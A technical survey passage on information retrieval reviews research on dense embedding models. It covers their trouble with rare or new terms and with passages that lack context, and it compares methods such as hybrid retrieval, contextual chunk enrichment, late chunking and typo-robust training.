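NV-Embed, which is built on a large language model, beats the older Contriever by about 10 points on PopQA's common names but by less than 3 on its rare ones. BM25 does better on PopQA's rare names than on its common ones, probably because a rare name occurs in few passages, which makes the right one easier to find. On EntityQuestions, the two newest models match BM25 on rare names, so Zhang and colleagues' claim that BM25 beats every dense model on rare names is clearly true only for PopQA.

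All these names have Wikipedia pages, which language models usually read in training. A name coined last month would probably be harder.

Some models also have trouble finding ordinary subjects. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, searched for random Wikipedia subjects using the opening paragraphs of related subjects, and counted how often the right subject appeared in the first 50 of 800 results. The rate was about 11% for Contriever, compared with 6% for a random order. The subjects that a model often missed lay close together in its vector space, so a simple predictor could estimate from a subject's vector how easy it would be to find, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.78 across eight models. This lets a developer identify the subjects a model is likely to miss before anyone searches the collection.

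### Medical queries with no matching concept

*Hierarchical Retrieval with Out-Of-Vocabulary Queries* (Dilworth, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines searches of SNOMED CT, a large hierarchy of medical concepts that health systems use to record diagnoses and treatments. Of 54,986 real searches in the SNOMED CT online browser, only 15.1% matched the wording of a term in the hierarchy. Some of the others were probably misspellings, abbreviations or different wordings of concepts already in SNOMED CT, rather than new concepts.

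Dilworth and colleagues call a query "out of vocabulary" if SNOMED CT has no equivalent concept, whether or not the query's words appeared in the embedding model's training data. For example, the best available answer for "cold-induced tingling in fingers" is the closest broader concept, "Paresthesia of finger" (tingling or numbness).

The researchers tested 100 such queries, taken from medical questions, and a second set of concepts added to SNOMED CT between 2014 and 2017. SapBERT is an embedding model trained on pairs of medical synonyms. To make HiT and OnT, the researchers trained SBERT further on the SNOMED CT hierarchy, so that each concept lies near its parent and general concepts lie near the centre of the space. The scores are mean reciprocal rank, multiplied by 100. In the columns marked "broader", concepts up to four levels above the closest one also count as correct.

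| Method | 100 queries, closest | 100 queries, broader | Added concepts, closest | Added concepts, broader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| SBERT | 11 | 12 | 17 | 19 |
| SapBERT | 14 | 15 | 25 | 26 |
| HiT | 14 | 24 | 11 | 54 |
| OnT | 13 | 18 | 25 | 47 |

BM25 does worst here, although it did best on PopQA's rare names. "Tingling" and "paresthesia" are spelled too differently to match by spelling, so a method has to match them by meaning. The test also puts BM25 at a disadvantage because Dilworth and colleagues chose the 100 queries for wording that differed from every SNOMED CT term, and gave all the methods only each concept's main name, without its synonyms.

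Training on the SNOMED CT hierarchy helps HiT find relevant broader concepts, which it often ranks near the top. But it is no better than SapBERT at finding the closest concept, and it is much worse on the added concepts. The evidence is also limited because one person labelled the 100 queries and the embedding models were small and several years old. SapBERT dates from 2021, so it had probably seen many of the concepts added by 2017.

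### Remedies that leave the text as it is

A search engine can run lexical and dense retrieval side by side, an arrangement called hybrid retrieval. A common way to merge the two lists, reciprocal rank fusion, gives each document the score

1/(60 + rank in the lexical list) + 1/(60 + rank in the dense list)

Suppose a page about voxelotor ranks first in the lexical list and 50th in the dense list. Its combined score is 1/61 + 1/110, or 0.025. A page about another drug that ranks first in the dense list but does not appear in the lexical list gets 1/61, or 0.016, so the voxelotor page ranks above it.

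Zhang and colleagues tried a simpler combination, in which a small classifier sends each question either to BM25 or to a dense model that they had trained on rare names. This raised the score on PopQA's rare names from 74.5 to 79.1, but slightly lowered the score on the common names in EntityQuestions, from 62.7 to 61.8. Adding lexical retrieval takes little compute and needs no knowledge of the new term, but it does little for a user who misspells the term or describes it in other words.

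Further training can teach an embedding model unfamiliar terms. Zhang and colleagues generated questions about rare names from Wikidata, embedded them with Contriever, and had a second model try to reconstruct each question from its vector. They then trained Contriever on the questions the second model could reconstruct, expecting these to be easier to learn. Contriever's score on PopQA's rare names rose from 52.3 to 74.5, well above BM25's. Training on the same number of randomly chosen questions gave 66.8, so most of the gain came from the extra training and the rest from the selection.

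Sciavolino and colleagues had found that extra training data did not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues may have got a better result because they built their training questions in much the same way as the test questions, so the model became familiar with their form. But its score on common names rose by only 1.3 points, which suggests that it mainly learned about less common names. It still failed on names with unusual spellings, such as "Ern Noskó", which accounted for 72% of the 50 errors the researchers examined. A model trained this way also goes out of date when new names appear.

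Developers can also add whole words to the tokenizer's vocabulary so that it no longer splits them. Each new token's starting vector is commonly the average of the vectors of its old pieces. This average contains no information that the pieces lacked, so the model learns the word's meaning only through further training on text that uses it.

*Beyond Initialization Loss* (Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 ways to choose the starting vectors for 25,600 Hindi tokens added to a language model. The best methods based each new token's vector on the smaller tokens it replaced. With the best of these, the model needed less than a sixth of the training it needed when every new token started near the average of the entire vocabulary. The study used a text-generating model, but an embedding model has the same kind of token table.

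*ChEmbed* (2025) adapts an embedding model to chemistry search by putting 900 chemical tokens into unused places in its vocabulary and training it on chemical literature. The adapted model reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.882, compared with 0.096 for the older ChemicalBERT. This shows that a specialised model can search chemical texts well, but the two models also differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't show how much the new tokens contributed.

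Adding a glossary to the documents supplies knowledge the embedding model lacks without changing the model. Taghavi and colleagues built a system that finds the names in each document and predicts which ones the embedding model will handle badly. It uses BM25 to search for those names in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. It then either appends the paragraphs it finds to a copy of the document or has a language model insert short explanations in brackets after the names. The index also keeps the original document.

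The tests covered eight embedding models and three benchmarks of difficult searches. Appending paragraphs raised nDCG on the three benchmarks by an average of 3.4, 6.8 and 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, and explanations written by the language model raised it by 2.4, 2.2 and 1.8 points. Newer models also benefited. On the BRIGHT benchmark, appended paragraphs raised Qwen3-Embedding's nDCG@10 from 10.8 to 16.6. There were exceptions, such as Jina-v3, which did worse on another benchmark with the language model's explanations.

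The added text helps more when it is relevant. On part of BRIGHT, BGE-M3 scored 10.4 without additions and 10.9 with random Wikipedia paragraphs. It scored 12.6 with paragraphs about every name in the document and 13.9 with paragraphs about only the names the model was likely to handle badly. BRIGHT tests searches that require reasoning, not searches for new terms, so the gain for new terms could differ.

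### What a language model needs in order to explain a new term

A language model rewriting a query has to guess what a new term means unless it learned the term in training or receives a source that explains it.

Kim and colleagues collected 4,271 recent Korean words, dated each one and asked 21 language models to define them. The table shows the average percentage of correct definitions, separately for words that appeared before and after each model's training data ended.

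| Models | Information given | Older words | Newer words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 commercial models | The word alone | 34.7 | 11.1 |
| 13 commercial models | The word in one sentence | 51.7 | 31.2 |
| 8 open models | The word alone | 11.1 | 1.1 |
| 8 open models | The word in one sentence | 31.4 | 15.3 |

The averages include some old models, but even the best result for newer words was 25.8% from the word alone and 51.8% with a sentence. Many of the words are informal, and models may do better on technical terms in English. The models did much better when choosing which of four words filled a gap in a sentence. The commercial models got 83.3% of the newer words right on this task, so they could often place a word correctly without being able to define it.

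A model's training cutoff date is also a poor guide to which words it knows. Five models that Kim and colleagues examined year by year could define only 13% to 30% of the words from the last year of their training data. Few people had written about those words by then. A language model slightly newer than the embedding model may therefore add little knowledge of recent terms.

For very recent terms, a system has to give the language model a source, such as a company glossary or a current encyclopedia. Taghavi and colleagues' system does this when it adds explanations to documents. But it finds the source by searching for the term with BM25, so the source must already have an entry for the term under the spelling that the text uses.

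## Missing context and adding it before embedding

Search systems produce many texts with missing context. Operators usually split long documents into passages of a few hundred tokens, called chunks, and embed each one separately, because embedding models accept a limited amount of text and readers want the relevant paragraph rather than the whole report. A sentence that was clear in the full document may be unclear in a chunk because it refers only to "the company" or "it".

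A language model needs an outside source to explain a new term, but the subject of a passage is usually named elsewhere in the same document, which the collection's owner already has.

### What a passage loses

Wang, Reimers and Gurevych (2023), in *DAPR*, give the example of a user looking for musicians who have played at the Half Moon in Putney. The passage that lists them refers only to "the venue". To find out how common such cases are, they ran BM25 and three neural search models on 3,610 queries from Natural Questions. All four methods scored zero on 895 of the queries. The researchers checked these by hand and found that for 479 of them (53.5% of the 895, or 13% of all the queries), no relevant passage could answer the query without the rest of its document.

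The most common causes were a pronoun or general noun in place of a name (22% of the query-passage pairs they checked) and a main topic that the passage never mentions (21%). In another 10%, the reader had to combine the passage with a fact from elsewhere in the document. Unexplained acronyms accounted for only 1%.

Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* gives an example from a collection of company filings. A user asks about the revenue growth of ACME Corp in Q2 2023, and the relevant passage reads "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter." The only content word it shares with the query is "revenue", and it names neither the company nor the quarter. Its vector can represent a small rise in quarterly revenue, but many other filings contain nearly the same sentence, and nothing in this passage places its vector closer to the query than theirs.

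The repaired version adds a sentence before the original, which stays unchanged. The new sentence identifies the passage as part of a filing on ACME's performance in Q2 2023 and gives the previous quarter's revenue, $314 million. The passage now contains five of the six words, which helps BM25, and the embedding model can place it near other texts about ACME and that quarter.

The added sentence is about twice as long as the original, so it would make up most of the embedding in a model that averages token vectors. In practice, passages are longer. If 100 tokens of context precede an 800-token passage, the context makes up a ninth of the average.

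### Three ways to add the context

The simplest repair is to put the document's title in front of every passage. On the 479 hard queries, this raised the nDCG@10 of Wang and colleagues' three neural models from 0 to between 33.6 and 39.8 (out of 100). The scores started at zero because the researchers chose queries that these models had failed, so almost any change would have raised them a little. Two more elaborate repairs achieved much less. Adding automatically chosen key phrases gave scores of 12 to 17, and writing the full name after each "the venue" or "it" gave 12 to 13.

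On a collection of biomedical papers, however, adding titles lowered the three models' scores by 8 to 12 points. These titles averaged 22 tokens, compared with 5 to 8 in the other collections, and often contained terms that appeared in neither the query nor the passage. In one web collection, 10% of the titles were unusable because they were empty or contained only punctuation.

For each passage, Anthropic's Contextual Retrieval gives a language model the passage and the whole document, and asks it to write a short context that situates the passage in the document. The operator puts this context, usually 50 to 100 tokens long, in front of the passage, then embeds the combined text and adds it to the BM25 index. Because the method changes only the text, it works with every embedding model.

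The cost comes from calling the language model once for each passage, with the whole document as input each time. An 8,000-token document cut into 800-token passages needs ten such calls. Prompt caching, which stores the processed document between calls, avoids most of this repetition. With caching and Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, Anthropic put the one-time cost at $1.02 per million document tokens.

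Late chunking, which Günther, Mohr and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds no text. The embedding model first processes the whole document, or as much of it as fits, so that attention can mix information from every part into each token's vector. Only then does the software divide the document into passages, averaging the token vectors of each passage c separately:

v(c) = (1/|c|) Σ h(t)

Here |c| is the number of tokens in the passage, and h(t) is the vector of token t after the model has read the whole document. *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (Conti et al., 2025) gives the example "He became emperor in 1804". If an earlier paragraph names Napoleon, the vector for "He" can reflect that name before the token vectors are averaged.

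Late chunking needs no language model and takes about as long as ordinary embedding, though it uses more memory. It requires an embedding model that accepts long inputs and, normally, pools by averaging. The developer also needs access to the model's individual token vectors, which rules out services that return only the finished vector. Late chunking leaves the passage's text unchanged, so it doesn't improve BM25 search or identify "he" for a person or language model that later reads the passage.

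### The original results

In 2024, Anthropic tested its method on computer code, fiction and scientific papers, measuring the share of relevant items missing from the first 20 results. With the best embedding model, adding the written contexts to passages reduced this share from 5.7% to 3.7%. Adding a BM25 index of the same passages and contexts lowered it to 2.9%, and re-ranking the results with another model lowered it to 1.9%.

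Only the first reduction measures the effect of context alone. The second also includes the effect of adding BM25, and the third includes the effects of adding both BM25 and re-ranking. Anthropic also sells the language model that wrote the contexts, and Conti and colleagues note that Anthropic's test data are not public.

*Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original tests of late chunking, which used public data, with the same small embedding model. The table gives nDCG@10 for documents cut into fixed-length passages.

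| Test set | Original: separate passages | Original: late chunking | Repeat: separate passages | Repeat: late chunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.642 | 0.661 | 0.638 | 0.652 |
| NFCorpus | 0.235 | 0.300 | 0.226 | 0.304 |
| FiQA | 0.333 | 0.338 | 0.331 | 0.337 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.634 | 0.647 | 0.626 | 0.647 |

The gains are real but mostly small. The one large gain, on the medical collection NFCorpus, shrinks to 0.017 when the text is split at the ends of sentences, so much of it apparently came from making up for badly placed splits.

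Zhou and colleagues also found that late chunking worsened the results of searches within a single book. They suggest that the added context makes passages from the same document harder to tell apart. For example, knowing that a passage comes from *Moby-Dick* helps when searching a whole library, but not when looking for a particular page of the book.

### Tests built to require context

Most search benchmarks use passages that make sense on their own, so they can't show much benefit from adding context. Conti and colleagues built ConTEB, a set of eight tests in which the rest of the document should help. For two of them, Football and Geography, a language model removed the subject's name from every passage except the first in each document. For a third, Insurance, people wrote questions that are ambiguous to anyone who doesn't know the document's structure. The other five use existing questions.

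The table gives nDCG@10, multiplied by 100, for one embedding model used in four ways. The last column shows InSeNT, the researchers' own method, which trains the model for late chunking.

| Test | Separate passages | Contextual Retrieval | Late chunking | InSeNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 19.1 | 53.9 | 54.6 | 63.9 |
| Geography | 56.2 | 89.4 | 89.6 | 90.7 |
| Insurance | 12.4 | 100.0 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
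| Covid-QA | 61.7 | 60.7 | 40.0 | 56.0 |
| ESG Reports | 36.8 | 34.8 | 31.7 | 43.1 |
| Average of MLDR, SQuAD and NarrativeQA | 76.6 | 80.1 | 77.1 | 83.6 |
| Average of all eight | 52.0 | 72.4 | 61.0 | 75.6 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the first three tests, which were designed to require context. On the other five, Contextual Retrieval raises the average only from 65.6 to 67.1, and late chunking lowers it to 60.6, mainly because of Covid-QA. Questions in Covid-QA tend to match technical terms in the passage itself, so including information from the rest of the paper mostly adds noise to the passage's vector.

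InSeNT recovers much of the loss on Covid-QA. Its training pushes the query away from passages in other documents, which helps each passage's vector reflect its document's subject. It also pushes the query away from other passages in the same document, which keeps neighbouring passages distinct. Training the model on the same data without late chunking brought no improvement over the untrained model. InSeNT lowered the score on ordinary searches from 63.2 to 60.4. Its training data also included material from MLDR, SQuAD and NarrativeQA, so its results on those three are less impressive than they look.

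Contextual Retrieval took 1,891 milliseconds to index each document, and late chunking took 16. On the same hardware, a million documents of the same length would take about 22 days with Contextual Retrieval and a little over four hours with late chunking. In *CRAwLeR*, Jalocha and Michelsen (2026) dispute the conclusion that Contextual Retrieval hardly scales. They argue that a stable collection needs to be indexed only once, and that the comparison does not fully count the data preparation and training that InSeNT requires. They reproduced ConTEB's results for Contextual Retrieval but could not reproduce those for InSeNT.

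They also doubt that all of ConTEB's questions require context, since Conti and colleagues reused many of them from other datasets and did not check a sample of the final set. Their own benchmark uses Danish and Polish laws, which are full of cross-references. Under one provision, the police are to be reimbursed in the cases covered by paragraph 4(1), and only in that paragraph are these defined as cases in which an officer fails to complete training through their own fault.

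A language model wrote the questions, and Jalocha and Michelsen discarded any that BM25 or the embedding model BGE-M3 could already answer from the separate passages. After Contextual Retrieval, BGE-M3 placed the right passage in the first ten results for 55% of the Danish questions and 59% of the Polish ones. Flawed questions may explain some of the remaining failures, because only 46 of the 56 questions checked by hand met all the researchers' requirements.

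The contexts the language model wrote were a larger problem. The researchers examined four sound Polish questions that both search methods had missed, and in each case the added context only paraphrased the passage or supplied nothing new. The model was given the whole law but did not follow the cross-reference. Asking for a short description of where a passage belongs may not be enough when the missing fact is in one particular paragraph.

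### Contextual Retrieval against late chunking

*Reconstructing Context* (Merola and Singh, 2025) compared the two methods on a fifth of NFCorpus. With the embedding model alone, passages with written contexts reached an nDCG@10 of 0.295, late chunking 0.294, and passages without any context 0.291. The full Contextual Retrieval system, which added BM25 and re-ranking to the written contexts, reached 0.308.

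The contexts made more difference when combined with BM25 and re-ranking. The score rose from 0.288 with the original passages to 0.308 with the enriched ones, perhaps because BM25 could match words in the added text. The contexts came from a small language model, compressed to save memory, so a better model might have produced a larger gain.

In another of their tests, late chunking lowered BGE-M3's score from 0.225 to 0.067, probably because the model normally takes its vector from a special marker at the start of the text, not from an average. However, the same model scored only 0.018 with ordinary passages in the smaller test, so the setup may also have been faulty.

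*When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison, tested eight ways of preparing documents with three embedding models and collections of up to six million documents. The expensive methods, Contextual Retrieval and late chunking, rarely did significantly better than cutting the text every 512 tokens. The table shows the percentage of relevant documents among the first 100 results for a million Wikipedia pages.

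| Method | EmbeddingGemma | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | Snowflake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-length passages | 94.7 | 94.0 | 92.9 |
| Title added | 95.0 | 94.3 | 93.1 |
| Contextual Retrieval | 94.3 | 93.9 | 93.3 |
| Late chunking | 94.0 | 88.8 | 89.1 |

Adding a summary of the document to every passage was often the best method for ordering the first ten results, but it rarely beat adding the title by a significant margin. Caspari and colleagues estimate that Contextual Retrieval would cost between $9.60 and $14.73 for 10,000 documents with a paid language model. At that rate, a million documents would cost roughly $1,000 to $1,500.

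These results seem to contradict ConTEB's, but the two studies count success differently. Caspari and colleagues counted a search as successful if it found any passage from the right document, while ConTEB requires the right passage. A document whose key passage mentions only "the venue" usually has another passage that names the venue. On Wang and colleagues' hard queries, one model scored zero for finding the right passages but 63.9 for finding the documents that contained them.

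An operator who only needs to find the right document can therefore start by adding the document's title to each passage, which costs almost nothing. Paying a language model to write context for each passage is more likely to be worthwhile when the system must find the exact passage and many passages don't name their subject.

### Adding questions and events to the index

An operator can store restatements of a passage next to the original instead of adding context to it. *QAEA-DR* (Tan, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to turn each text into question-answer pairs and short descriptions of events, with fields such as time, place, subject and impact. A second language model graded the output, and the first rewrote whatever scored too low. The researchers then embedded the results and added them to the index, either as separate vectors or merged into one vector for all the questions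 and one for all the events.

On 1,083 Chinese news articles, separate vectors raised the average nDCG@1, which scores only the first result, from 71.7 to 80.5 with text generated by GPT-3.5-turbo. They also made the index almost 18 times as large. On another Chinese collection, with shorter texts that contained some typos and irrelevant material, separate vectors lowered the scores and merged vectors raised them by less than a point. On a small sample of MS MARCO, merged vectors raised the stronger embedding model's score only from 95.9 to 96.2, because there was little room for improvement.

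The language model reads each text on its own, so this method can make a buried fact easier to find but can't name a company the text never mentions. The method can also repair damaged characters. In one MS MARCO passage, a faulty conversion had replaced the dash in "Myers–Briggs" with a string of codes. The passage ranked 324th for a question about the Myers-Briggs personality test, but a generated question-answer pair with the correct name ranked first.

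Tan and colleagues also tested the method on noisy documents by inserting random letters, digits and spaces into MS MARCO texts. When the inserted strings were as long as the text itself, the question-answer pairs kept 0.20% of the noise and the event descriptions 4.38%. The score for an index of question-answer pairs alone fell from 94.0 to 92.2, while the score for the complete index stayed at about 96.2.

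This is weaker evidence for repairing noisy documents than it seems. A language model can easily recognise a string such as "DtAfgJndLj" as meaningless and leave it out. But if a scanned report has "15 mg" where the original had "1.5 mg", or one drug's name in place of another's, nothing obvious marks the error, and the model may copy it into a confident answer. The random strings were also added to the text, so most of the original words presumably survived. Tan and colleagues do not report how the embedding model performed on the noisy texts alone, so a recovery share cannot be calculated.

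### Why a query on its own is harder

In all these methods, the language model or the embedding model reads a source before adding anything. For example, a passage about "MS" may come from a leaflet that spells out "multiple sclerosis" in its first line, and the owner can check an added sentence against that leaflet. But *Cross-Document Topic-Aligned Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that Contextual Retrieval works within one document, so it can't supply facts that are only in others. Anthropic suggests giving the language model a glossary of terms that other documents define.

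The query "MS symptoms" comes with no such source. "MS" could mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, and a language model given only those two words has to guess, usually choosing the more common meaning. If the user is a cardiologist, an expansion about multiple sclerosis will move the query's vector away from the right pages. Prompting a language model to enrich a standalone text before classifying it carries the same risk. To do better than a guess, the system needs information about the user's situation, such as earlier messages in the conversation or the page where the user started the search.

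## Training embedding models to tolerate misspellings

A developer can train an embedding model to give a misspelled text nearly the same vector as the correct version, instead of repairing the text. Facebook researchers did this for single words in *Misspelling Oblivious Word Embeddings* (2019) by adding a term to fastText's loss that pulled each misspelling's vector towards that of the intended word. But each word still had the same vector in every sentence.

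Later methods apply the same idea to whole queries. Most date from 2021 to 2024, and researchers tested them almost entirely on BERT-type search models, so the same training may improve current models less than the scores suggest.

### Misspelled queries as training data

The simplest method changes the training data without changing the loss function. In *Dealing with Typos for BERT-based Passage Retrieval and Ranking*, Zhuang and Zuccon (2021) randomly misspelled some of the training queries and kept the passages that answered them. In the version that Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas used, the model trains on either the original query or a misspelled copy, with equal probability.

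Suppose the training query "where was president Lincoln born" is misspelled as "where was president Lincon born". The contrastive loss pulls both versions towards the passage about Lincoln's birth, so they end up near each other even though training never compares them directly. On MS MARCO, training this way raised the mean reciprocal rank for misspelled queries from 15.1 to 22.0 (multiplied by 100, as in all the scores below), while the score on clean queries stayed at about 28.

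### Self-teaching

Zhuang and Zuccon later added a direct comparison between the two spellings, which they call self-teaching. The model first scores a set of candidate passages for the clean query q and converts the scores to shares that add up to 1:

P(p | q) = exp(q · p) / Σ exp(q · pᵢ)

It does the same for the misspelled query q′. The loss is then

−log P(p⁺ | q) + Σ P(p | q′) log [ P(p | q′) / P(p | q) ]

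The first term is the usual contrastive loss, with p⁺ as the relevant passage. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of shares departs from another. It is zero when the two queries give each passage the same share, and it rises steeply when the misspelled query gives a large share to a passage that got a small share from the clean query.

Suppose the clean query gives three passages shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the misspelled query gives them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The second term is 0.42. If training moves the misspelled query's shares to 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the term falls to 0.02.

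The same model provides both sets of shares, so the method needs no separate teacher. In the second term, training treats the clean query's shares as fixed. Otherwise, the model could also lower the loss by making the clean query's ranking worse until it matched the misspelled query's. Zhuang and Zuccon found that holding these shares fixed made training more stable and raised scores slightly.

Self-teaching compares passage scores rather than query vectors, so a misspelling can move the query's vector without penalty as long as the differences between the passage scores stay the same. This suits search, which depends only on the order of the passages.

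### Aligning the two spellings

Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas instead compared the query vectors, by adding a second contrastive loss:

−log [ exp(q · q′) / ( exp(q · q′) + Σ exp(q · n) ) ]

Here n stands for unrelated queries. The loss falls as the clean and misspelled queries move towards each other and away from the unrelated ones. On its own, this loss raised the score on misspelled MS MARCO queries to 19.4, less than the 22.0 from training on misspelled queries. The two methods together reached 22.8.

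The combined method must have recovered some of the meaning of the misspelled words, because it did better than an ordinary model that received the queries with those words deleted. This was true whether or not the deleted words were important. Learning to ignore unrecognised words could still account for some of the gain.

The combined method recovered 59% of the loss when errors could fall in any word, but only 40% when they fell in the phrases that the query shares with the relevant passage, where errors mattered most. As the misspelled word became rarer in the training data, the model's scores fell sharply, although its advantage over the other methods grew.

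Tasawong and colleagues added the reverse task, in which the model starts from a passage and has to pick out the query that belongs to it. Their loss has four parts:

(1 − β) × [ (1 − γ) × C(passages) + γ × C(queries) ] + β × [ (1 − σ) × K(passages) + σ × K(queries) ]

The two C terms are contrastive losses for clean queries, one for choosing the right passage and one for choosing the right query. The two K terms are Kullback-Leibler divergences that pull the misspelled queries' shares towards those of the clean queries in each task. The constants β, γ and σ set the weights.

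Training the model to choose between queries forces it to separate similar ones, such as "where was president Lincoln born" and "where was president Grant born". A misspelling can then move the Lincoln query's embedding further from its original position before it becomes closer to the Grant query.

Tasawong and colleagues also gave the model 40 misspelled versions of each query at a time, where self-teaching had used one. This raised self-teaching's score on misspelled MS MARCO queries from 23.7 to 24.9, and adding the reverse task raised it to 26.0. Using 20 versions worked as well on misspelled queries as using 40, and reduced training time from 31 hours to 23.

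Their contrastive loss for choosing a query still counted only the clean query as correct. In *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning*, Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas counted the misspelled versions as correct too:

−(1/|X⁺|) Σ log [ exp(x · x⁺) / ( exp(x · x⁺) + Σ exp(x · x⁻) ) ]

Here, x is a passage, X⁺ is the set containing its clean query and all the misspelled versions, and each x⁻ is a query that belongs to another passage. The formula averages the ordinary contrastive loss over the queries in X⁺, so training moves the passage's embedding toward all of them at once.

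Adding this to Tasawong and colleagues' method raised the score on misspelled MS MARCO queries only from 25.9 to 26.1. A simpler model improved from 14.0 to 21.3, but its original version was trained without misspelled queries, so the larger gain mostly shows the value of including misspellings in training at all.

### Reading letters or images

All these methods leave BERT's tokenizer in place, so "wierd" still reaches the network as three unrelated fragments. CharacterBERT replaces the tokenizer's vocabulary with a table of 262 character vectors. A small network combines the vectors for each word's characters into one word vector, which BERT's usual layers then process. The network therefore computes the vectors for "wierd" and "weird" from the same letters in a slightly different order.

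Zhuang and Zuccon found that, even with the extra step, CharacterBERT took only one millisecond longer per query than BERT, partly because its later layers have fewer tokens to process. BERT lost more performance as a misspelling changed more of its tokens, while CharacterBERT with self-teaching lost less on the errors that broke up BERT's tokens most.

LEA, a method from 2023, keeps the tokenizer but gives the network information about spelling. As Hagen and colleagues describe it, LEA adds a learned bias to the attention scores based on how similar the texts look. Two words with nearly the same letters can then attend to each other strongly even if they share no tokens. But LEA's developers designed it for models that read both texts together. It can help compare two product descriptions or re-rank a short list of results, but it does not produce document vectors that a search engine could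 store in advance.

RETVec, which Google researchers published in 2023, writes each character's Unicode number in binary and passes the binary digits for each word through a small network. Its developers trained this network to give a word and its misspelled forms similar vectors. They built it for text classifiers, and Google uses it in Gmail to filter spam, which often contains deliberate misspellings.

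Pixel-based models read text as an image. The training software draws each sentence, cuts the image into small patches, hides some of them and trains the model to reconstruct the hidden ones. A typing error changes one part of the image and leaves the rest nearly unchanged. Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared one such model, PIXEL, with BERT on two classification tasks in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*. They fine-tuned both models on clean text and then added errors with MULTYPO, which imitates human typing.

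At a 40% error rate, BERT's input grew by about 29% because the tokenizer split more words, while PIXEL's shrank by about 1%. BERT lost 20% of its accuracy on film-review sentiment and 24% on judging whether one sentence follows from another, while PIXEL lost 3.5% and 7%, respectively.

However, PIXEL starts from a lower level of performance and is harder to train. On the sentence-pair task, a small increase in the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, reduced successful PIXEL runs from nine in ten to none. All of BERT's runs succeeded at both rates.

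In the test most relevant to embeddings, Tang and colleagues left each network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its averaged vectors. PIXEL reached 66.7% accuracy on the film reviews and BERT 86.1%. After full fine-tuning, PIXEL reached 85.9% and BERT 92.3%. Without training the whole network for a task, PIXEL's vectors apparently contain little usable information about meaning. Contrastive training might supply that information, but Tang and colleagues did not test it or search.

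### Clean and misspelled scores compared

Tasawong and colleagues retrained the main methods with the same data and settings, so their comparison is the fairest. The table gives mean reciprocal rank for MS MARCO, which has artificial errors, and nDCG@10 for DL-Typo, which has real ones. "Alignment" includes training on misspelled queries.

| Network and training | MS MARCO, clean | MS MARCO, misspelled | DL-Typo, clean | DL-Typo, misspelled |
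|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, clean queries only | 33.1 | 14.3 | 68.2 | 27.6 |
| BERT, misspelled queries added | 33.4 | 22.7 | 68.2 | 39.8 |
| BERT, alignment | 33.5 | 23.4 | 66.8 | 38.7 |
| BERT, self-teaching | 33.3 | 23.7 | 67.7 | 39.2 |
| BERT, Tasawong's four-part loss | 33.6 | 26.0 | 67.3 | 43.2 |
| CharacterBERT, clean queries only | 32.1 | 16.2 | 64.3 | 26.8 |
| CharacterBERT, misspelled queries added | 32.6 | 25.8 | 63.1 | 41.4 |
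| CharacterBERT, alignment | 33.0 | 26.3 | 67.7 | 46.6 |
| CharacterBERT, self-teaching | 33.2 | 27.4 | 65.0 | 46.9 |
| CharacterBERT, Tasawong's four-part loss | 33.2 | 28.8 | 67.3 | 52.9 |

None of the methods lowered the score on correctly spelled queries in MS MARCO. With BERT, just adding misspelled queries to the training data gave a recovery share of 45% on MS MARCO, and the four-part loss raised it to 62%. On the real errors in DL-Typo, the shares were only 30% and 38%. The three simpler methods differ by about a point on DL-Typo with BERT, which is too small a difference to be meaningful with 60 queries.

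Letter-based input hardly helps by itself. When trained without misspelled queries, CharacterBERT scores two points higher than BERT on MS MARCO's misspelled queries and slightly lower on those in DL-Typo. Letter-based input apparently lets the network learn that "wierd" and "weird" are the same word, but the network still needs misspelled examples to learn from. When trained with the four-part loss, CharacterBERT recovers 77% of the drop in BERT's score caused by artificial errors and 62% of the drop caused by real ones.

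The highest scores came from adding misspellings to pretraining, the stage in which a network learns language before it is trained for search. In ToRoDer, a method from Zhuang and colleagues, a program hides about 30% of a passage's tokens and misspells another 30%, and the main network compresses the result into one vector. A much weaker network, with two layers instead of twelve, receives this vector and the passage with all the hidden and misspelled words blanked out, and has to restore the original words. It can't do this well without the vector, so training pushes the main network to encode the intended words there.

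After pretraining, Zhuang and colleagues discarded the small network and trained the main one for search, using self-teaching and the scores of a slower, more accurate ranking model. The trained model scored 40.8 on clean MS MARCO queries and 38.3 on misspelled ones, a loss of 6%. On DL-Typo, it scored 68.4 on clean queries and 59.8 on misspelled ones. The 59.8 may be too low, because an average of 2.65 of the first ten passages the model returned had no relevance grade and were counted as irrelevant.

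SimLM, which had similar pretraining but on clean text, scored 41.0 on the original MS MARCO queries and 23.6 on misspelled ones. Its later training also included no misspelled queries, so pretraining alone does not explain ToRoDer's lead of almost 15 points on misspelled queries. ToRoDer also takes more computation to train. Its pretraining ran on eight powerful processors, while Zhuang and Zuccon trained their earlier models in about a day on one.

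### Models built on large language models

The general-purpose embedding models that Li and colleagues tested scored 6% to 12% lower on misspelled MS MARCO queries, without special training on misspellings. BERT scores 23% lower and CharacterBERT 13% lower, even after training with the four-part loss. The comparison is rough because the studies used different measures, but it suggests that training on typos could recover much less in the newer models.

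Hagen and colleagues tried such training on E5-Mistral and on CharacterBERT, which had already been trained with self-teaching. They altered about half a million training queries by introducing three kinds of misspelling, removing stopwords, or swapping two words. They retrained all of CharacterBERT. For E5-Mistral, they kept the model's parameters fixed and trained only a short series of vectors, which replaced the written instruction given with each query.

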